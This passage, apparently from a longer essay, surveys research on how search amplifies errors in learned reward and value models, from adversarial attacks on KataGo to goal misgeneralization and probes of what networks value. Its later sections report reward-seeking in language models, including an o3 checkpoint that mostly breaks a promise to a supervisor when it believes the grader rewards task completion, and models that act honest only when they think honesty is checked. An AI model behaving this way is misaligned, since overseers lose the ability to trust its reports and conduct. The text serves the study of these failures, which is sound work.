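The encircled-group attack exploits a much larger error of this kind. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures it. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The attacker won 82 percent of 50 games against a million visits and 72 percent of 50 against ten million, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Searching as far as the capture would have corrected its estimate, but the search presumably spent few visits on the moves leading there because the network rated them as hopeless for the attacker.

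The weakness is simple enough for people to exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the program's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. Against a network from May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

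Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others, training new attackers against each. With 65,536 visits per move, KataGo's own network of May 2024, which had seen many more attack positions, lost 56 percent of its games. A network that had gone through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence lost 42 percent. A new engine that used a vision transformer, a different network architecture, lost 78 percent. Since changing the architecture did not help, the researchers suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. The May 2024 network was the newest they tested, so the 56 percent figure may not apply to KataGo in late 2026.

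Deeper search helped against some of these attackers. One attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4 percent when it searched with 4,096. The final count also made every KataGo defeat unmistakable, and its developers could add the positions to its training.

### Planning with a learned reward model

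Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied what search does when a learned reward model replaces the rules. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Each simulated robot starts from a simple policy copied from recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner makes 256 random variations on the policy's next 20 actions and scores each one. It then averages the variations, weighting those with higher scores more heavily, and carries out the first action of the average. Like tree search, this method looks ahead and ranks what it finds.

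A number called the temperature, λ, sets how hard the planner searches. Each plan's weight is proportional to

$$e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$$

so at λ = 3 many plans count, and at λ = 0.01 nearly all the weight goes to the highest score. The planner used the exact simulator to predict the effects of its actions, which means that errors in a world model could not cause any of the failures.

The reward models learned from comparisons between short clips. For the two walking robots, a cheetah and a one-legged hopper, crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs. Their choices agreed with the true ranking on 73 percent of pairs for the cheetah and 64 percent for the hopper. For a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, a program supplied comparisons with deliberate mistakes. The two researchers also compared some pairs without knowing the true scores. The table gives the true return, which the planner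 never saw.

| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

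With a learned reward, harder search made the result worse in every column. This is over-optimization, where the planner optimizes so hard against the imperfect scorer it uses to rank plans that the true result declines. The most extreme case is the drawer task with human labels, where the starting policy opened the drawer in all ten runs and hard search opened it in none of 20.

The hopper did badly even with the true reward. Its score dropped from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search, and in most of these runs it toppled over before the end. Each plan covers only 20 steps, so a fall on step 25 doesn't lower the plan's score. A planner can therefore fail with a perfect reward if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Adding a value estimate at the end of each plan would account for later steps, but the estimate would have to be right.

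Search did not always do harm. On a window-opening task, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 with every number of labels the researchers tried. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, it also stopped doing harm on the drawer task, but on the plate task it still lowered the return from 977 to 319. The experiments used small networks in simulation, and most of the results come from 10 or 20 runs.

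### A bound on what a planner can gain

Bakshi and Bose also prove how far a planner can trust its scores at a single decision. Take *N* candidate plans and keep the best *k* with equal weight. The gain is how much better these plans are, on average, than all *N* candidates. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the candidates. An error that raises every score equally doesn't count, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Then

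$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \;\le\; \sigma \times s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1}$$

The quantity *s* measures how far the planner is from treating all candidate plans alike. It is 0 if the planner keeps every plan and about 16 if it keeps only the best of 256.

Suppose there are 256 plans whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The gain that the planner can guarantee is the predicted gain minus the largest possible error.

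| Plans kept | Predicted gain | *s* | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 7.9 | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 1.95 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 1.27 | 1.7 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 across all the plans can wipe out a gain of 2.8, because a single plan can account for almost all of that deviation. If the scorer overrates one plan by 3.2 and is nearly exact on the other 255, the standard deviation of its errors is still 0.2. A planner that takes only the highest score may well take that plan. A planner that averages the 64 highest-scoring plans gives it a weight of 1/64, so the overrating adds only about 0.05 to the error.

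Considering more plans weakens the guarantee for a planner that keeps only the best one. With 1,024 candidates, the highest score rises to about 3.2, but the largest possible error doubles to 6.4. If the errors vary as much as the scores, the planner cannot guarantee any gain.

The bound describes the worst case. If the errors were random noise unrelated to the quality of the plans, the best of the 256 would have an average true gain of about 2.7, and hard search would be the right choice. An overseer who knows only the size of the errors can't tell which case applies. The bound also covers only a single decision. The robot arm makes 150 in a run, and each can take it further from the situations its reward model was trained on.

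### Why accurate reward models gave no warning

The drawer model with 500 synthetic labels matched 88 percent of the comparisons held back from training. But when Bakshi and Bose used it to score the planner's own candidates, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The hopper's reward model had a correlation of only 0.08 for single steps on its labelled data, but reached 0.66 on the planner's candidates. Held-back comparisons come from the same recordings as the training data, while the planner has to choose among small variations on one plan, often in situations the recordings never included.

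The human labels for the drawer produced the highest held-out accuracy, 97 percent, and the worst planning. The labeller could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same pairs, ordered by their true returns. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the models were trained on all 300 pairs, and did equally well when 55 random pairs were dropped. It never opened the drawer when the 55 pairs the labeller could not decide were dropped instead. Planning apparently depended on the order of nearly equal clips, which people judge least reliably. In a recorded run, the arm stopped and pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

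Monitoring the reward model's estimate during operation would have revealed the failure only in some cases. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the estimate rose sharply as the true return fell, so an overseer would have seen apparent progress. On the drawer task with human labels, and on the plate task, the estimate fell along with the true return. The researchers think that in these cases the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at each step but no longer did when it planned again a moment later.

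### When the world model is wrong

A planner can also fail because it mispredicts what its actions will do. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that search for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a picture of the goal. The planners' world models predict latent states, as MuZero's does, rather than pictures. The search tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, generates 300 new ones similar to those, and repeats.

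On a task called Wall, the agent has to pass through a door into another room. The plan succeeded on 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39 percent after 30, and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted outcome kept improving. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52 percent of the problems it had solved in some earlier round. The researchers compare such plans to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier confidently gives the wrong label. The world model's predicted distance from the goal barely separated failures from successes, with a score of 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5.

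Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the training data. In the pictures the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The world model therefore predicted about half the true change in position, and the search found plans with oversized actions that relied on this error. When they retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82 percent. The original model's error on ordinary test data had looked normal, as had the accuracy of the drawer's reward model.

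How often this happens varies a lot. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had solved at some point, and six lost at most 8 percent.

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) separated errors of the world model from errors of the scorer. They carried out every candidate plan in the simulator, then reranked the plans by the same measure of distance from the goal, using the real outcome instead of the predicted one. Any remaining error had to come from the scorer. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means picking at random, the error in a maze fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so the world model had caused nearly all of it. On a task of pushing a block into place, the error fell only from 0.58 to 0.53 because the distance measure itself was poor.

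Yet the larger of two search budgets produced more successes on both tasks, raising the rate on the block task from 12.5 to 67.4 percent. This is consistent with the decline on Wall, because success could have peaked somewhere between the two budgets. The gains show that even an unreliable score can guide a search towards better plans at first. In the final round of the larger searches, however, the top-scoring candidate succeeded about as often as one drawn at random, so the score was by then little help in choosing between candidates.

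*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a planner that improves its actions in many small steps. The real distance from the goal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90, while the predicted distance kept falling. The world model ranked recorded actions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41 between predicted and real outcomes. For actions found by the planner's long searches, the correlation was −0.03. These actions all have excellent predicted scores, so the differences between their scores mostly reflect prediction errors.

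### Overrated values

Even with an accurate world model, search can make an agent worse if the value estimate at the end of each plan is too high. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compares two similar agents with and without search. The agents' world models were comparably accurate, but search improved one agent on 12 of 17 tasks and made the other worse on 16 of the same 17.

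The proposed cause is a mismatch in training. Search is too slow to run for every training example, so the value network learns to predict what would happen if the faster policy network chose all later actions. But search chooses the actions the agent takes. The value network must therefore rate actions whose consequences rarely appear in its training data, and nothing corrects it when it overestimates them. In the agent that search harmed, adding search increased this overestimation on nearly every task.

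Chang and colleagues also give an example where search fails even though the planner's world model and values are perfect. The planner faces a chain of decisions with ten options each, where only one option leads onwards and the rest rule out any reward. If it tries 1,000 random sequences, it has a 63 percent chance of finding the right one when the chain has three decisions, but only about a one in ten million chance when the chain has ten.

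The same trade-off appears when language models search through possible answers. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search, which extends each partial answer by a step in several ways, scores the results and keeps the best few. Keeping four partial answers means comparing 16 candidates at every step. The paper tested two scorers on 5,975 questions with three models. When the scorer was the model's own confidence in its text, widening the search from one partial answer to four made no difference to one model and lowered the accuracy of the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points. All three models improved, by between 3.4 and 8.9 points, when the scorer was a separate network trained to judge steps of reasoning.

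Their explanation starts from the fact that the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If a correct step is better than a wrong one by Δ, and the scorer's noise has a standard deviation of σ, they estimate that search helps up to about

$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. That gives 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ and 91 if it is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

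The formula shows when the best wrong candidate will tend to outscore the correct one, but this does not prove that search does harm. If the noise is independent of quality, a correct step is still more likely to score highest than any single wrong one, so choosing by score still beats choosing at random. A real decline would require a scorer that tends to favour wrong steps, for example because they are fluent. The evidence for a decline is also weak, since the 5.4-point drop had a standard error of 3.4 points. The evidence for gains with the better scorer is more convincing.

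### Whether AlphaZero pursues the reward or its own estimate

AI safety researchers have disagreed about what an engine like AlphaZero optimizes. The disagreement began with a claim that reward only shapes a network during training and is not what the resulting agent aims at. Some people accept this for agents that act without planning but think it fails for agents that search, because search explicitly looks for the best outcome.

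If a search follows every line of play to the end and scores it by the actual reward, the system as a whole optimizes the reward. AlphaZero stops most lines early and scores them with its network's value estimate instead, so it optimizes the estimate.

How much this matters depends on how often the search reaches terminal positions. If a share *f* of the passes through a move end in finished games, the average score for that move is

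$$Q = f \times (\text{average result}) + (1-f) \times (\text{average estimate})$$

Suppose the estimates are too high by 0.3. If 5 percent of passes reach the end of the game, *Q* is too high by 0.285. If 90 percent do, the error shrinks to 0.03. More passes reach the end in a simple endgame than in the opening, so AlphaZero is closer there to pursuing the result rather than the estimate.

In ordinary games the two descriptions predict much the same moves, because training keeps the estimate close to the results. They differ in the encircled-group games, where KataGo followed its estimate into positions that it rated at 99 percent and lost. Supporters of the opposing view could answer that these defeats count against KataGo only because its makers trained it to win, and that further training on such games does correct the estimate. That answer describes the training well, but an overseer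 needs to know the estimate to predict the next move.

For the household robot, *f* is zero, because its evening has no terminal position. Its owner could learn from the search code that the robot picks the highest-scoring plan, but not which plans score highly.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to search less. On Wall, stopping at the best round would have kept success at 56 percent instead of 39, but someone has to find that round by carrying out plans and seeing which succeed. Replanning after each action also helps, because the agent can respond to what actually happened. In Zhang and Li's maze, it raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 percent. But the agent has to act on a bad plan before it can correct it, so replanning helps little if the first action can't be undone, such as throwing something away.

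Tian and colleagues repaired the planner without changing the world model. They trained a small network to infer the total of the actions between two consecutive predicted states. If this total differs from that of the actions in the plan, the plan gets a worse score. On Wall, the check raised success after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 percent. It added at most 3.1 percent to planning time on the tasks they timed. It did not significantly help planners that rarely produced false plans, and success for one of them fell from 67 to 52 percent. Like the consistency checks on game engines, the check can't detect a wrong objective.

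Liu and colleagues used the world model to choose among 100 plans instead of improving them. A separate network, trained on recorded behaviour, proposed the plans. The average distance from the goal was 20.2, lower than after any amount of the original search, and planning took less computation. This method requires training another network, and its proposals will tend to resemble the recorded behaviour.

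To counter overrated values, Chang and colleagues trained ten value networks and always used the lowest estimate. On one group of tasks, the agent's average score was 1.46 without search, 0.67 with plain search, and 1.54 with search using the lowest estimate. On another group, the agent still did slightly worse than it had without search. Running ten networks and a search at every step also takes substantially more computation.

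Bakshi and Bose tried a similar method, subtracting a penalty where five reward models disagreed. It raised the return on the drawer task with synthetic labels from 504 to 801 but failed on the plate task and with human labels. Models trained on the same comparisons make many of the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

Labeling states the planner visits worked better. The researchers kept the total at 500 labels for the drawer but took half of them from the planner's own runs. Hard search then scored 834, below the starting policy's 898, but adding the penalty for disagreement raised its score to 975. This approach needs no extra labels, but someone has to run the planner with a faulty reward model first, which is harmless in a simulator.

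The safest proposed remedy uses the bound to limit the search. Before the planner starts, a judge ranks 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans. The planner estimates the reward model's errors from the share of pairs that the model ranks the same way, then searches only as hard as the bound allows. When the judge used the true returns, the robot arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. Its return was 86 to 94 percent of the starting policy's, so the rule prevented disasters, but the starting policy alone would have done better on both tasks. On the window task, limiting the search lost part of the gain that harder search would have brought.

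A real robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to be the judge, and a person who shares the reward model's blind spot cannot reveal it. When the researcher who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened the drawer in all 10 when the other researcher ranked the pairs, or when the calculation accounted for the many pairs that the first researcher had called ties.

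## Looking inside a network for what it values

Human judges can share a reward model's blind spots, so an overseer might rely on them less by examining the network itself. One method is probing, or training a simple predictor on the network's internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. Another is intervention, or changing one thing in the network or its input and observing the output.

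The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for an input, and *ĉ* is the probe's prediction of some fact about that input. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* using examples for which the researchers already know the fact. If the probe then predicts well on new examples, the layer contains information about the fact. The network may not use that information, though, and an overseer has to intervene on the network to find out.

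### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess suits probing because a program can compute the correct label for a position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network for human concepts ranging from passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, to mobility and a full evaluation of the position. Older chess engines contain code that computes simple versions of many such concepts, so the researchers could label as many positions as they liked and check every prediction the probes made.

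A probe that predicts a concept accurately may have computed it on its own, since the board contains all the information needed. To allow for this, the researchers also trained probes on the network's raw input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the input, so the network had already partly computed them. The predictions usually matched the human concepts only partially, which suggests that AlphaZero's versions differ somewhat from the human ones.

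The researchers also tried to predict the value estimate from the concepts. In the simplest form, this means finding weights *wᵢ* such that

$$V(s) \approx b + \sum_i w_i\, c_i(s)$$

where *cᵢ(s)* is the amount of concept *i* in position *s*. Early in training, the estimate depended mostly on material, meaning the pieces each side has. King safety and mobility became important predictors only later.

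Such weights roughly show what the network scores highly, but they can mislead. An extra queen adds to both material and mobility, so several ways of splitting the credit between the two may fit the same estimates. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

A large weight on material also doesn't show whether an engine treats pieces as a means to winning or as an end in themselves. Finished games would settle that for the engine, but not for a household robot whose value estimate puts a large weight on clear counters.

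### Editing the world of a Crafter agent

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) used interventions instead of probes. Its agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where it gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries to mine a diamond. Each of the game's 22 achievements earns a reward of 1 the first time the agent manages it, and each point of health gained or lost adds or subtracts 0.1.

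The researchers froze the agent's value network after 10 billion steps of training and collected 10,000 new games. They then edited single features of recorded situations and compared the value estimates. For example, they took situations where the agent stood in front of a diamond with an iron pickaxe, and removed the pickaxe, the diamond or both, changing nothing else. If the network has learned that mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, it should assign the original situation the highest of the four values.

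| What the researchers edited | Expected result | How often it held |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest value with both present | 95.6% of 3,483 situations |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Highest value with both present | 87.7% of 6,567 |
| Ripe plant changed to unripe | Higher value when ripe, since only ripe plants are edible | 99.3% of 1,883 |
| Visible water, health and thirst | Water adds most value when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 82.3% of 9,473 |
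| Visible cows, health and hunger | Cows add most value when the agent is hungry and in poor health | 83.2% of 9,692 |

A network that ranked the four diamond situations at random would pass only a quarter of the time. But the results all come from a single training run, so another agent might have learned different shortcuts.

The value estimate starts high in each game and falls to nearly zero as the agent collects achievements. This puzzled the researchers because the agent has no memory, so it cannot track what it has done. They suspected that the network was using the inventory, the display of tools and materials the agent is carrying, as a measure of progress. To test this, they took one scene from a fifth of the way through each game and another from four-fifths of the way through, then swapped the inventories. In 89.1 percent of games, both scenes had a lower value with the late inventory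 than with the early one.

This shortcut is sensible, since an agent with an iron pickaxe has already earned the reward for making one, but it complicates the tests. The network usually gives stone a lower value when the agent has a wooden pickaxe than when it has none, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. The lower value could be right, because an agent without a pickaxe can still earn the reward for making one. An overseer who expects the wrong ordering will therefore mistake a correct value for a failure to learn that stone requires a pickaxe.

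The agent also ended 69 percent of its games by walking into lava. Death by lava carries no penalty, whereas starving brings a penalty for each point of health lost. Even an agent that recovers its health has a net loss, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Just before the agent entered the lava, its value estimate was negative in 71.8 percent of cases. When the researchers trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the lava deaths stopped and the agent did better at the two hardest achievements. The original value network had apparently learned its reward quite well, and the problem was the reward itself.

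### Whether an edit can tell a means from an end

The pickaxe raises the value when there is a diamond to mine, while a fuller inventory generally lowers it. We would expect this if the pickaxe is a means, and a single edit would not have shown it. But the test doesn't show that the diamond is an end. Suppose mining it earned nothing, but the agent could sell it one step later for a reward of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Discounted by one step, the sale would be worth exactly 1, so the correct values for all four situations would be unchanged.

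Many rewards fit the same values, which is a familiar problem when an agent's reward is unknown. In Crafter, anyone can resolve it by reading the reward formula.

AlphaZero's search uses the value estimate to choose each move, but the Crafter agent acts on its policy network alone. Its value network only guided training, and the policy may have learned something different from what the value network learned. An overseer who wants to know what such an agent pursues has to edit situations and watch its actions, as well as examine the value network.

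### Value-related units in language models

Language models usually have no separate value output to edit. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something similar in the models' internal activity. They trained a small probe to predict the reward a model would get for its answer to a question, which was 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training pushed each prediction towards the one at the next step, and the last prediction towards the actual reward.

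The researchers then removed the probe's inputs one group at a time, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well even with fewer than 1 percent of its inputs left. The researchers call these remaining inputs value neurons, by analogy with brain cells that respond to how valuable something is. Each one is a single number in the model's internal state.

The predictions were measured by AUC, the chance that a question the model will get right receives a higher score than one it will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four small models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67 before the model started writing its answer, compared with 0.52 for the models' stated confidence.

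Stated confidence looks nearly useless in that comparison, though for Llama-3.1-8B it did as well as the value neurons on mathematics, at 0.69. The value neurons' advantage is also less impressive against a cruder method, the length of the question. Length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets of questions. The researchers also reported results for whichever number of remaining inputs worked best, which may slightly overstate their method's performance.

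To see whether a model uses these neurons, the researchers set the top 1 percent in one layer to zero. One model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers they tried. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, the model scored 74.6 percent. Scores on factual recall tests changed little, with one rising from 42.6 to 46.2 percent and another falling from 27.2 to 24.2 percent.

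Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large values and so contribute to many tasks. A simpler explanation for the difference between the tests may be that solving a mathematics problem takes many steps, so small amounts of damage can add up, while recalling a fact may take only a few words.

Even if the neurons represent the chance of success, they don't reveal what the model would pursue outside the test. The researchers chose to give a correct answer a value of 1 and trained the probe to predict that value. A probe trained to predict whether an answer will exceed 500 words would probably find useful neurons too, but that wouldn't show that the model wants to write long answers. A student can know whether an essay will get a good mark without caring about marks. Similarly, a model that aims to help its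 users and one that aims to deceive them could be equally good at mathematics and at predicting their own scores.

### Two goals that agree in training

The robot that learned to aim at clear counters is an example of goal misgeneralization. This happens when an agent learns a goal that earns high reward in training, then competently pursues it in new situations where the designers wanted something else. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

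A simple version shows why training didn't correct it. The agent starts on square 5 in a row of nine squares, and the coin is on square 9. Reaching the coin earns 1 and ends the game, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right both take four steps and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. The starting square has a value of 0.9³, or 0.729, for both.

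If the coin is moved to square 3, the coin-seeking agent turns left and reaches it in two steps, while the other runs right and earns nothing. A value network that tracks the coin would change its estimate to 0.9, while one that tracks the right-hand edge would still predict 0.729. An edit like those in Crafter can therefore expose the error, provided the overseer thinks of moving the coin. If the coin had been on the left in one training level out of 100, running right would have earned 99 percent of the possible reward, so the training signal to correct this behavior would have been weak.

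In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young examined how such goals form. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve had one goal throughout, while the others learned one goal and then trained on another. They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen, with 100 runs for each pair.

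The agents mostly made sensible choices between two unfamiliar objects, although their training didn't require it. The researchers gave each object a score and predicted choices from the gap between two scores, using the same formula as reward models. On pairs they had held back, these predictions were right 89.7 percent of the time about which object an agent would reach more often, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

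Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained to find a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Preferences learned in the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second goal had none of those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have. The order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences.

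Brown and Young also predicted agents' preferences from their training histories by simulating how a few hidden variables would change under each reward. This worked well, including for kinds of training the method had not been fitted to. The mazes are far simpler than anything a language model deals with, but language models also go through several stages of training. An overseer who looks only at the last reward may therefore learn little about what a model will pursue in a new situation.

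### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

Pleasing the grader, the automated process that scores the agent's work, is one goal that nearly always agrees with the intended one in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, reward-seeking looks the same as serving the developers.

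The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. Their simplest test used a choice of coding style with no right answer, between two ways of building a list, called comprehensions and for-loops. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

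$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where *R* is the share of answers that use style *f*. The first term is for the copy trained to believe that the grader *G* prefers *f* and the other party *D* prefers the alternative. The second is for the copy with the opposite beliefs. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

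The experiment needs two parties because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early version with only one party, the researchers told a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models often recognize such a statement as a test. In one trial, a model chose the user's preferred style because it reasoned that the graders were looking for it.

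The method gave the right answer in cases where the researchers already knew it. They trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model showed a gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

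They then tested several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of parties stayed fairly flat. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

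| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the model also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The later version might therefore look very honest in a test simply because it believed the grader was checking for honesty. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because they mention honesty so often. This makes the gaps more informative than the separate percentages.

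The results may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the models, how much training they had, or how well the documents changed their beliefs.

### When reward-seeking spreads

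Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose reasoning about the grader works in every environment, but a trick that works in only one is 1,000 times as common at first. Each round of training makes whatever earned reward 1% more common. After 1,000 rounds in one environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. With ten environments and 100 rounds in each, each environment's own trick grows by a factor of only 2.7, while reasoning about the grader grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends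 up nearly eight times as common as any one trick.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was at the start. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because the researchers compared stages of one training run and did not change how varied the training was.

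A trait doesn't have to cause success in order to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. If *s* measures how strongly an answer shows a trait, and *w* is how many times likelier training makes that answer, then the average changes by

$$\Delta\bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,s) + \mathbb{E}[\,w\,\Delta s\,]$$

The first term covers answers becoming more or less common, and the second covers changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. Suppose 30 percent of answers mention the grader, and a round of training makes these answers 7 percent more likely on average. If the second term is zero, the share rises by 0.3 × 0.07, to 32.1 percent. The rise is the same whether mentioning the grader helped or merely tended to occur in good answers.

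The researchers tested this on internal features of a language model as it learned to solve school math problems. They kept the second term at zero by freezing the part of the network that computes the features. The equation accurately described how the features changed over 20 rounds. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would become more or less common, but not by how much. An overseer could use such correlations to decide which traits to watch during training.

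### What would count as finding an objective

A model that follows the grader may want approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would do very well in training. An experimenter could try to tell these motives apart using documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour but developers keep the models that show another. Until someone does, the grader gap shows whose preference a model follows when preferences conflict, but not why the model follows it.

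Suppose researchers think they have found the kitchen robot's objective in an internal feature that tracks how clear the counter is. A probe that reads the feature accurately would be weak evidence, since the robot needs to know the state of the counter whatever its objective. They would learn more by predicting what the robot will do in kitchens where clear counters and the owner's wishes conflict, and by blocking its usual methods. A robot that has only a habit of sweeping things into a bag will probably stop when there is no bag, but one that aims at a clear counter will look for another way to clear it.

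Changing the feature should then change what the robot pursues without making it clumsy. If it starts dropping plates, the researchers have damaged a skill, as may have happened when Xu and colleagues switched off the value neurons. The same doubt applies to an Anthropic result that Højmark and colleagues cite. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This may have weakened the model's concern for the grader, or only its ability to predict what would score well.

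To find out whether the robot values a clear counter for its own sake, the researchers would have to remove anything else it might gain by clearing it. They could train the robot to believe that nobody will inspect the kitchen and that its reward now depends on something else. If it stops clearing the counter, it was probably doing so for approval or reward. If it continues, and finds new ways to clear the counter when they block the old ones, a clear counter is a much better candidate for its objective, at least in kitchens like those they tested.

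## Proofs, software tests and other partly fixed objectives

The rules of chess fix the whole objective, while the household robot has to learn nearly all of its objective. Much of the work AI agents now do falls in between, because a computer can check part of what people want from it. The result of a game is easy to check because the rule that decides it is public, covers everything that counts and doesn't change, a computer can run that rule, and replaying a game takes little computation. Other kinds of result meet only some of these conditions.

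| Condition | Computer-checked proofs | Software tests | Forecasts and business results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Yes, but the definitions can run to thousands of lines | Often, but an agent can exploit tests it can see | Yes for well-worded forecasts, less so for business success |
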